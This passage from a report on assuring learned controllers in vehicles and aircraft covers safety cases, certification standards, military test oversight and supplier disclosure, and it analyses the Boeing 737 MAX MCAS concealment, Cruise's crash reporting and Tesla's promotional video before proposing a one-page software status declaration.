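### From test results to a safety case

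Because no practical number of test hours is enough, teams combine test hours with other evidence in a safety case. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. The paper is mainly about generative AI, but the structure of claims, arguments and evidence comes from older engineering.

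For the port truck, the main claim might be that it always stops before it reaches a person. One supporting claim is that the brakes respond within 0.6 seconds, with bench measurements as evidence. Another is that the controller starts braking early enough, with simulated runs as evidence. If the simulation used a brake delay of 0.1 seconds, the main claim can be false even though both sets of evidence are accurate. The argument joining the two supporting claims therefore needs evidence that the simulated brakes matched those measured on the bench.

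Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS) is a University of York method for producing the part of a safety case that covers a learned component. It has six stages: defining the component's role in the system, setting its safety requirements, managing data, training, verification and deployment. AMLAS assumes that the requirements from the wider system are correct, so someone else has to supply the evidence for them. Supplying that evidence is much of the work when the vehicle or machine is new.

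AMLAS was written for supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to controllers that learn by trial and error. A simulator replaces the data set, and the developers have to show that the simulator is accurate and covers the operating conditions. A separate team plans the verification tests and keeps them hidden from the developers.

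They demonstrated five of the stages on a simulated delivery vehicle that had to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle or staying too long in unsafe zones.

| | Requirement | Developers' 1,000 trials | 500 random verification trials | 250 trials starting near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reached the goal** | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| **Average time in unsafe zones** | At most 20 steps | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 |
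| **Hit the obstacle** | At most 10% | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The vehicle passed the random trials but missed two requirements when it started close to the obstacle, so Imrie and colleagues advise going back to the planning stage. They describe the sixth stage, deployment, but don't carry it out.

The deliberately difficult starts were worth testing, but the results are weaker evidence than the pass marks suggest. The 60.2% success rate, from 1,000 trials, has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, and the 57.6% rate has a standard error of about 3 points, so neither establishes whether the true rate is above or below 60%. The requirement on unsafe zones also set a limit of 20 steps for each mission, and many missions could have exceeded it even though the average was 15.5. A stricter verifier would have examined the longest missions before passing the vehicle even on the random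 trials.

The demonstration also didn't test the controller in a new vehicle, because the vehicle existed only in the simulator used for training. Imrie and colleagues plan to repeat the work with a physical robot. They mention an earlier safety case for a learned component on a small physical car, but its developers applied only three stages of AMLAS, after the component was finished.

Pai works in the opposite direction, starting from the safety an aircraft needs and deriving the accuracy its network must have. His example is a system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a No Entry sign. The safety analysis assigns the learned detector a failure target of 2 in 10,000. The aircraft taxis at up to 15.4 metres a second, the pilot takes 3 seconds to react, and the brakes slow the aircraft at 6 metres per second squared. The system has to detect a sign from 85 metres away, and reacting and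 braking take up 66 of those metres. The aircraft covers the remaining 19 metres in 1.2 seconds, during which the detector examines 12 images.

If the system confirms a sign after six detections in 12 images, and misses are independent, the detector can miss about 12% of images and still meet the target for each sign. A new aircraft that slows at only 4 metres per second squared has time for only five images. If three detections are needed, the detector must miss fewer than 3% of images, so the weaker brakes make the requirement for the same network more than four times as strict. Independence is also doubtful, because fog that hides a sign in one image will probably hide it in the next. If all the images failed together, the detector could miss no more than 2 signs in 10,000.

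Pai presents this as an initial method and applies it only to an illustrative system, assuming the camera works normally. The method is still a good model for an integrator because it includes the host's braking in the calculation.

A safety argument can also use evidence about a component collected during operation. In *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance*, Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues (2025) monitor a network that reads traffic signs for a line of automated vehicles. A statistical test compares incoming images with the training images, and a second program combines the result with speed, distance and sensor quality to decide how cautiously to drive. The researchers demonstrated this only in simulation. The image test could detect unfamiliar images on a new vehicle, but not weaker brakes, because the brakes don't affect how a speed sign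 looks.

### Official rules and the people to apply them

In civil aviation, the main standard for learned software is still a draft. Two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, have been writing it together since 2019, under the name ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. The committee's August 2025 slides, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave a publication target of June 2026. The committee's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, now gives 31 December 2026.

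The first edition will leave out the controllers that most concern a buyer of dangerous machinery. It will cover only networks that learned from labelled examples and don't change in use. It will also exclude levels A and B, the strictest of aviation's assurance levels, which apply to functions whose failure would have the most severe effects. The committee has left reinforcement learning to a second edition, and EUROCAE lists a June 2027 study of what that would require.

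Regulators have made a little more progress. In June 2026 EASA proposed a new issue of its guidance, which extends to reinforcement learning and advanced automation, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. The agency took comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026). The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) works case by case. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the FAA's agreement with Collins Aerospace on how to certify a small network that suggests cruising altitudes. This function is low-risk, and the pilot still makes the decision.

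The FAA is also concerned that the joint standard emphasises the development process over evaluation of the finished product. That concern is justified for a new host, because a controller can be carefully trained for brakes that the host doesn't have. But the rule of three limits what tests of the finished product can show, so an assessor needs evidence from both the development process and the tests.

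The US military's immediate problem is a shortage of testing staff. The office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) sets test policy for the Pentagon and independently oversees the testing of major weapons. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff from 94 to 46 and end contractor support, according to Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon's testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025). He said a review had found redundant and non-essential work, and the department expected to save more than $300 million a year.

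Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports the results of a GAO audit. Authorised civilian posts at the oversight office fell from 126 to 30, then rose to 45. The office oversaw 173 programmes, down from 265, and these included only 15 of about 110 rapid-fielding efforts.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the changes streamlined some processes, but the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports GAO's concern that troops could receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls", though this is not a finding that the cuts have already hurt anyone. The armed services keep their own test teams, so testing continues, but with less independent checking.

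By August 2026 the office had also removed its annual reports on test results from public view, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). An official said adversaries could use AI tools to build profiles of US weaknesses from the reports.

### Testing with the people who will use it

The Air Force is trying to shorten development of its Collaborative Combat Aircraft by involving pilots from the start. Its Experimental Operations Unit, at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, has them work with the vendors and the test force while the aircraft and software are unfinished. Cantwell (2026), in *An Inside Look at the Air Force's Robot Wingmen*, reports that the unit hopes to cut development time from the usual 10 to 15 years to as little as two or three. Like a student pilot, the mission software has to hold position and avoid traffic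 before trying complex tactics.

Early users can find problems that a specification misses. Pilots first asked for as much information and control as possible, then wanted less as they gained experience, especially in simulators, so a display based only on their first requests would have been wrong. Pilots also want the software to explain after a flight, in their own terms, what it did and why. The Air Force is working with outside partners on tools for this.

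Pilots who help to develop a system also learn to work around its faults, as one of NASA's F-15 pilots did with the simulated tail failure. The final tests should therefore include pilots who are new to the system. Repeated success can also lead pilots to trust a system more than the evidence justifies. Fifty sorties without a failure may convince a pilot, but by the rule of three, the failure rate could still be as high as 6% per sortie.

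The unit's hope for overnight updates makes this harder. If each version flies for two hours without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate is 1.5 per hour, which is too high to be useful. Frequent updates are fine for finding faults early, provided the risk is low and the flight-control software stays unchanged. To measure a failure rate, the team has to freeze one version and fly it long enough to get a much lower bound.

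## Deciding who must know how finished the software is

A test team may know that the current version of a controller has run for only two hours. That knowledge protects people only if it reaches someone who can act on it, perhaps by lowering the speed limit or posting a lookout. Suppliers and buyers must therefore decide who is told each version's development status, meaning what engineers have built, tested, changed and left unfinished.

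### Four audiences and three kinds of withholding

Four groups might need to know how finished the software is: the integrator and testers, the regulator, the operator (including drivers and pilots), and the public. A supplier can keep any of them from knowing that a function exists, how mature it is, or what went wrong when people used it.

Pilots who have never heard of a function can't ask about it or practise switching it off, and those who know about it but believe it is finished may trust it too much. If nobody tells the next crew about a recent fault, they may meet it unprepared. The table lists what each group could do with the information.

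| | A function exists | It is immature | Something went wrong in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Integrator and tester** | Add it to the drawing of the control loop | Test it slowly, with a fallback | Reproduce the failure and look for the cause |
| **Regulator** | Decide whether it needs approval or extra training | Restrict the operating envelope | Suspend or recall the machines |
| **Operator** | Learn how to switch it off | Keep a trained person ready to take over | Avoid the conditions that caused the failure |
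| **Public** | Very little | Stay away from the test area, or refuse to ride | Refuse to ride, or press for an inquiry |

The public can do the least with information about the software. A pedestrian, for example, gains nothing from knowing its version number. Bystanders must rely mostly on the other three groups for protection, so it matters more that those groups have the details.

### When concealment makes an accident more likely

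Concealment raises the risk when it removes a precaution that somebody would otherwise have taken. Suppose that an immature controller has an accident on one mission in 100, and that safeguards such as a lower speed limit and a second operator would prevent 90% of those accidents. The expected number of accidents is

$$E = Np(1 - ae)$$

where $N$ is the number of missions, $p$ the chance of an accident without safeguards, $a$ the share of missions on which people use the safeguards, and $e$ the share of accidents that the safeguards prevent. With $N = 100$, $p = 0.01$ and $e = 0.9$:

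| Situation | $a$ | Expected accidents |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier hides the controller's status, and nobody takes precautions | 0 | 1.0 |
| Operators know, and always act on it | 1 | 0.1 |
| Operators know, but act on it half the time | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| Operators know, but do nothing | 0 | 1.0 |

Disclosure changes nothing if nobody would act on it, and little if the operators are already careful. A company that treats every new controller as unproven, and so uses the safeguards on 80% of missions even without disclosure, can expect 0.28 accidents. Disclosure would prevent at most 0.18 accidents there, compared with 0.9 at a company that had assumed the software was finished.

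A supplier that deceives a buyer who would have ignored the truth has still behaved badly, but its deception didn't cause the accident that followed. Openness also doesn't fix the software. The YFQ-42A was openly experimental and still crashed, though no one was injured. Anyone who blames an accident on secrecy should be able to name the missing precaution, the person who would have taken it, and a reason to think it would have worked.

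### MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX

The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 passengers and crew, involved all three kinds of withholding. The software was conventional rather than learned.

The MAX had larger engines than the previous 737, and they made the nose pitch up in tight, high-speed turns. Airliners don't normally make such turns, but the aircraft had to handle them acceptably to be certified. So Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. MCAS relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the air meets the wing.

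In the first design, MCAS could act only in that kind of turn, at about 0.6 to 0.8 times the speed of sound. Boeing later extended the range down to 0.2, which covers take-off and landing. These details come from a statement of facts that Boeing accepted as true in a 2021 agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, adds that in March 2016 two senior managers approved a redesign giving MCAS more power to move the stabilizer at low speed.

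Hours after that approval, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the flight crew's manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. The committee could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps.

Boeing disclosed the wider speed range to the FAA staff who judged whether the aircraft was airworthy, but not to the Aircraft Evaluation Group, a separate part of the agency that set the minimum training for pilots. Boeing employees had briefed that group in June 2015, when MCAS was still limited to high-speed turns, and nobody later corrected the description.

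With "Level B" training, a pilot who already flew the older 737 could qualify in a few hours on a tablet. "Level D" training would have required sessions in a full flight simulator, which cost airlines far more. In August 2016 the group provisionally chose Level B.

That November, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX was flying a simulator when MCAS came on at low speed. He wrote to a colleague, "so I basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". The U.S. Department of Justice says the two then kept quiet. A week later, and again in January 2017, the chief technical pilot asked the group to delete MCAS from its report on the aircraft because it operated outside the normal envelope. The group deleted it, and its final report in July 2017 required Level B training and did not mention MCAS. The manuals that American airlines gave their pilots did not mention MCAS either.

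Boeing also withheld two facts about how the aircraft performed. First, in a 2012 simulator test, one of its own pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure concedes that Boeing had no duty to report this test, but argues that there should be one. Second, Boeing knowingly delivered aircraft without a working alert for disagreement between the two angle-of-attack sensors, although the approved design included one.

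### Which precautions were missing?

On 28 October 2018, a faulty sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. A third pilot in the spare cockpit seat worked out that the stabilizer was moving by itself and told the crew to cut its power with two switches. The crew landed safely. The captain logged several warnings but not the stabilizer's movement or the use of the switches. The next day, with a different crew, MCAS pushed the same aircraft's nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people.

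*In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026), a Fifth Circuit appeal ruling in the case against Boeing, attributes both crashes to pilots' unfamiliarity with the changes to MCAS. This is a plausible but incomplete explanation of the Lion Air crash. The earlier flight shows that a pilot could save the aircraft with the switches, and a crew that knew about MCAS would have had a better chance of thinking to use them. A full entry in the maintenance log might have helped the crew just as much.

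The explanation is weaker for the Ethiopian Airlines crash of 10 March 2019, which killed 157 people. By then pilots could have heard of MCAS, because Boeing had named it in a message to airlines the previous November. Ethiopian investigators reported that the crew cut power to the stabilizer but could not move it by hand. MCAS acted again after the power came back on. A written warning was evidently not enough, and simulator practice, a redesign, or grounding the aircraft after the first crash would have been more useful.

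Telling a regulator doesn't guarantee precautions either. The FAA's airworthiness staff knew about the wider speed range and still certified the aircraft. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blames both Boeing's conduct and poor communication within the FAA. It also criticises the decision to let MCAS depend on one sensor.

A change to learned software would be harder to disclose. Boeing could have described the extension of MCAS in a single line, because the minimum speed at which it could activate fell from Mach 0.6 to Mach 0.2. A supplier that has retrained a network can honestly report only that the weights have changed and which tests it has and hasn't repeated.

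### The case against Boeing

In January 2021 prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States, but agreed to defer the case in return for just over $2.5 billion and improvements to its compliance programme. A jury acquitted Boeing's former chief technical pilot of fraud in 2022.

In May 2024 the Justice Department told the court that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up an adequate programme to prevent and detect fraud. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Boeing Company*, the two sides signed a new agreement on 29 May 2025 under which the government would drop the charge, and the court dismissed it on 6 November. Fortune (2025) reports that Boeing promised another $1.1 billion in fines, compensation for families, and spending on safety and quality.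 It also reports that Boeing could choose its own compliance consultant.

O'Connor said he had no authority to refuse. The Daily Record's *US appeals court upholds decision to dismiss Boeing criminal case* (2026) quotes his view that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability to ensure the safety of the flying public". Families of the victims appealed, but the Fifth Circuit ruled against them on 31 March 2026, holding that prosecutors had not violated the families' rights and that it had no power to review the merits of the dismissal. The court refused in May to rehear the case, according to Curley's *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case* (2026).

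Boeing has admitted the facts but has not been convicted over them. The prosecution began more than two years after the first crash. A buyer can't count on criminal law to produce the information in time.

### Cruise's reports of a crash

The Cruise case concerned facts about a crash, not the maturity of the software. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise said in its recall notice that the software had mistaken the crash for a side impact.

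Cruise met the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) the next day. According to the DMV's suspension order, the video Cruise showed ended when the car first stopped, and officials learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise disputed this at the time, saying it had shown the whole video. The DMV received the complete footage on 13 October and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

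Cruise's first written reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration also left out the dragging. In September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay the agency $1.5 million. In November 2024, the company admitted in a federal criminal case that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and accepted a $500,000 fine under a deferred prosecution agreement. California's utilities commission had already imposed a $112,500 penalty.

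If the DMV had known that Cruise's driverless cars might drag someone after a crash, it could have taken them off the road. Instead, they kept operating for three weeks, and any of them might have made the same mistake. But the DMV took 11 days to act after it had the full video, so the missing information can explain only part of the delay.

### Hidden immaturity in learned software

Neither case shows a supplier hiding that a learned controller was unfinished. MCAS followed written rules. Cruise's cars did use trained networks, but the false reports were about a single crash.

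A promotional video that Tesla released in October 2016 showed a car driving itself and told viewers that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. Reuters reported in January 2023 that Ashok Elluswamy, the head of Tesla's driver-assistance software, had testified that the car followed a route mapped in advance and that the video was not meant to show what customers could buy at the time. A test car hit a fence while trying to park itself during the filming.

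Tesla's driver-assistance software includes trained networks, so this is evidence that a company overstated to the public how finished such software was. It's much weaker evidence that the video caused an accident. Elluswamy was testifying in a lawsuit over a fatal 2018 crash, but Tesla settled before trial, so no jury decided whether the driver would have paid more attention if Tesla had described the software differently, and nobody has shown that he would have.

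### When silence is bad news

A buyer might learn something from a supplier's refusal to answer. Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) explain why silence can be revealing.

Suppose every supplier has a verified test score somewhere between 0 and 100, with all scores equally common, and can publish it at no cost. If all of them stay silent, a buyer will assume that each is average, at 50. A supplier with a score of 80 loses by this and publishes, as does everyone else above 50. The buyer now knows that the silent ones are below 50 and assumes an average of 25, so those between 25 and 50 publish too. If $t$ is the score at which a supplier doesn't care whether it publishes, then

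$$t = \frac{t}{2}$$

and the only solution is 0. Everybody publishes except perhaps the very worst, and a sensible buyer treats silence as the worst possible news.

The argument fails if suppliers lose something by publishing. If publishing reveals a trade secret worth 10 points to the supplier, the equation becomes $t - 10 = t/2$, and every supplier with a score below 20 stays silent.

It also fails if some suppliers have nothing to publish, as Ronald Dye showed in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). Suppose a quarter of suppliers haven't run the test, and can't prove that they haven't. The threshold is then the average score of everyone who is silent:

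$$t = \frac{0.25 \times 50 + 0.75 \times \frac{t}{100} \times \frac{t}{2}}{0.25 + 0.75 \times \frac{t}{100}}$$

This gives $t \approx 33$. A third of the suppliers with results now hide them, and half of all suppliers say nothing. A buyer can't tell which silent suppliers have bad results and which have none. This problem is realistic because missing tests are common with new learned software.

People may also be too trusting when information is withheld. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), Jin, Luca and Martin found that people who were told nothing were not sceptical enough about why, so others gained by hiding poor results.

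The 737 MAX pilots didn't know about MCAS, so they had no reason to be suspicious when nobody mentioned it. The FAA's training group did know about it, but had a description from 2015 and had made its provisional decision on the assumption that the aircraft's systems would not change significantly. The group had reason to take hearing nothing as a sign that nothing had changed. A supplier should therefore have to state regularly, in writing, either what has changed or that nothing has.

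### Reasons to keep the details private

Suppliers have legitimate reasons for secrecy. A reward function and a good simulator may have taken years to develop. A competitor could learn a lot from a list of the situations in which a controller fails, and an attacker could learn even more. If a detector misses people in a certain kind of clothing or light, criminals could use that information to avoid being seen. The Pentagon's test office gave a similar reason for taking its reports offline. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partners in six other countries, describes engineering data such as logic diagrams and safety-related information as highly valuable to attackers.

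A classified programme may have to hide even the existence of a function. An enemy who knew the limits of an uncrewed fighter could plan around them. The Air Force, for instance, kept most of its competition for mission autonomy secret until 2026.

Raw defect counts can also mislead. One supplier might log 400 faults in 10,000 hours of testing and another 40 faults in 100 hours. The first supplier's total is ten times higher even though its fault rate is ten times lower, at 0.04 an hour compared with 0.4. If a newspaper prints only the totals, the more thorough tester looks worse. Suppliers would soon learn to test less, or to record several faults as one.

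Confidential disclosure to testers and operators answers most of these objections. They are best able to add precautions, they can ask what a number means, and they can sign an agreement to keep the information confidential. A supplier can tell them that the simulated truck had a brake delay of 0.1 seconds without handing over the simulator. In a classified programme, testers and crew need security clearance, but they still need to know about faults, because hiding faults from them does not protect the programme from an enemy.

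The confidential approach works less well, though, when many people need the information. Thousands of pilots around the world flew the 737 MAX, and a document sent to all of them won't stay private for long. For an aircraft like that, the supplier has to accept that anything pilots need to know is effectively public.

People told in confidence may also keep quiet. The FAA relies on authorised representatives, Boeing employees who check the company's work on the agency's behalf. Four of them knew about the test pilot's ten-second response, and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. In a 2016 survey by Boeing, 39% of the representatives who replied said they perceived undue pressure. Somebody outside the supplier who has the power to stop the work should therefore receive the same information.

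Bystanders are the least protected when this information is secret, because they can't see the evidence or agree to the risk. The public should be able to find out that a machine is experimental, roughly where and when it operates, who is responsible for it, and whether it has seriously hurt anyone, but it doesn't need a fault log. Little of what the public needs would help a competitor. If a military programme has to withhold the place and time, it should keep the public out of the area.

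### A one-page status declaration

The supplier could sign and date a single page stating how finished the software is, which the integrator, tester, regulator and operator could all use as a starting point. The example below is for the driverless port truck.

| Entry | Example | What a reader can do |
|---|---|---|
| **Version** | Weights of 3 March. The controller can apply and release the brakes, and cannot steer | Check that the truck carries this version |
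| **Training host** | Simulated truck with a brake delay of 0.1 s and deceleration of 5 m/s² | Compare these figures with the real truck's 0.5 s and 4 m/s² |
| **Tested envelope** | Up to 6 m/s, full load, dry ground, 40 runs | Forbid higher speeds and wet ground |
| **Known faults** | Late braking for a person crouching beside a container, in 3 of 400 simulated runs | Keep people out of the container stacks |
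| **Open changes** | New brake valves in May, retrained weights in June | Schedule new tests and a temporary speed limit |
| **Disabled protections** | Emergency braking off during radar tests on the closed track | Clear the track and post a lookout |

The version entry should list every function that can move the machine, including any the supplier considers too minor to mention. Otherwise, a supplier could fill in the page accurately and still hide a function like MCAS.

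The supplier should write "not tested" for anything it has not tested, because a blank could mean anything. "No known faults" is of little use unless the supplier also states the amount of testing, since it is mildly reassuring after 400 suitable runs but means almost nothing after four. The page should expire whenever the weights, the host or a protection changes, and the supplier should confirm it at fixed intervals even if nothing has changed.

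For the 737 MAX, the page would have required Boeing to report the wider speed range as an open change, the ten-second test as a known fault, and the broken sensor alert as a disabled protection. It might have missed the dependence on a single sensor, because that was a deliberate design choice. But one of Boeing's authorised representatives had asked in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, so the entry for known faults should include engineers' unresolved safety questions.

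A supplier can still lie on the form, but it would have to make a false statement under its own name, which is riskier than staying silent and which the contract can penalize. The form also helps honest suppliers, because a colleague in another department can notice an outdated entry. With such a form, the FAA's airworthiness and training staff would have had the same document.

### What CISA asks of suppliers

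The guidance from CISA and its partners is for operators of critical infrastructure such as dams, water treatment works and traffic systems. Operational technology means programmable equipment that monitors or controls physical processes, so the port truck would fit the definition. The guidance is voluntary, and it lists what operators should demand from suppliers without placing any duty on the suppliers.

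| Entry in the declaration | What CISA tells operators to ask suppliers for |
|---|---|
| **Version** | Explicit details of AI features, and a software bill of materials, which lists the software's components |
| **Training host** | The supply chain of the AI model, such as where it is hosted, but not the machine it trained on |
| **Tested envelope** | No specific request, though operators should find out how the supplier tested the product |
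| **Known faults** | Notice of any sign that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action |
| **Open changes** | No request for advance notice of retraining |
| **Disabled protections** | Conditions for switching AI features on and off, under the operator's control, but no list of other protections that are off |

The request for notice of faults is strong because it requires the supplier to report an indication that the AI might act wrongly, without waiting for an accident. It goes beyond ordinary reports of security holes. The request for details of AI features directly addresses hidden functions, but only those that use AI. A conventional function like MCAS could go undeclared, so the declaration should cover every function that can move the machine, learned or not.

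The gaps are mostly about the host. CISA is concerned with cybersecurity as well as safety, and a list of software components helps an operator find a vulnerable program. But an operator couldn't tell from the list that a network was trained on brakes five times as fast as the real ones. Elsewhere in the guidance, CISA does tell operators to learn the states in which an AI system can fail, to test it on equipment that isn't in service, and to keep a way to return to conventional or manual control. To learn those states properly, an operator would need the supplier's training and test limits.

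Some of CISA's other requests belong in the contract, which should state whether the supplier may train on the operator's data, whether the product can work without a constant internet connection, and who can switch off its AI features. The right to switch them off is especially useful for a new machine, because it gives the operator a way to respond to a warning. On the port truck, the operator should have that right only if another controller or a driver is ready to take over the brakes.
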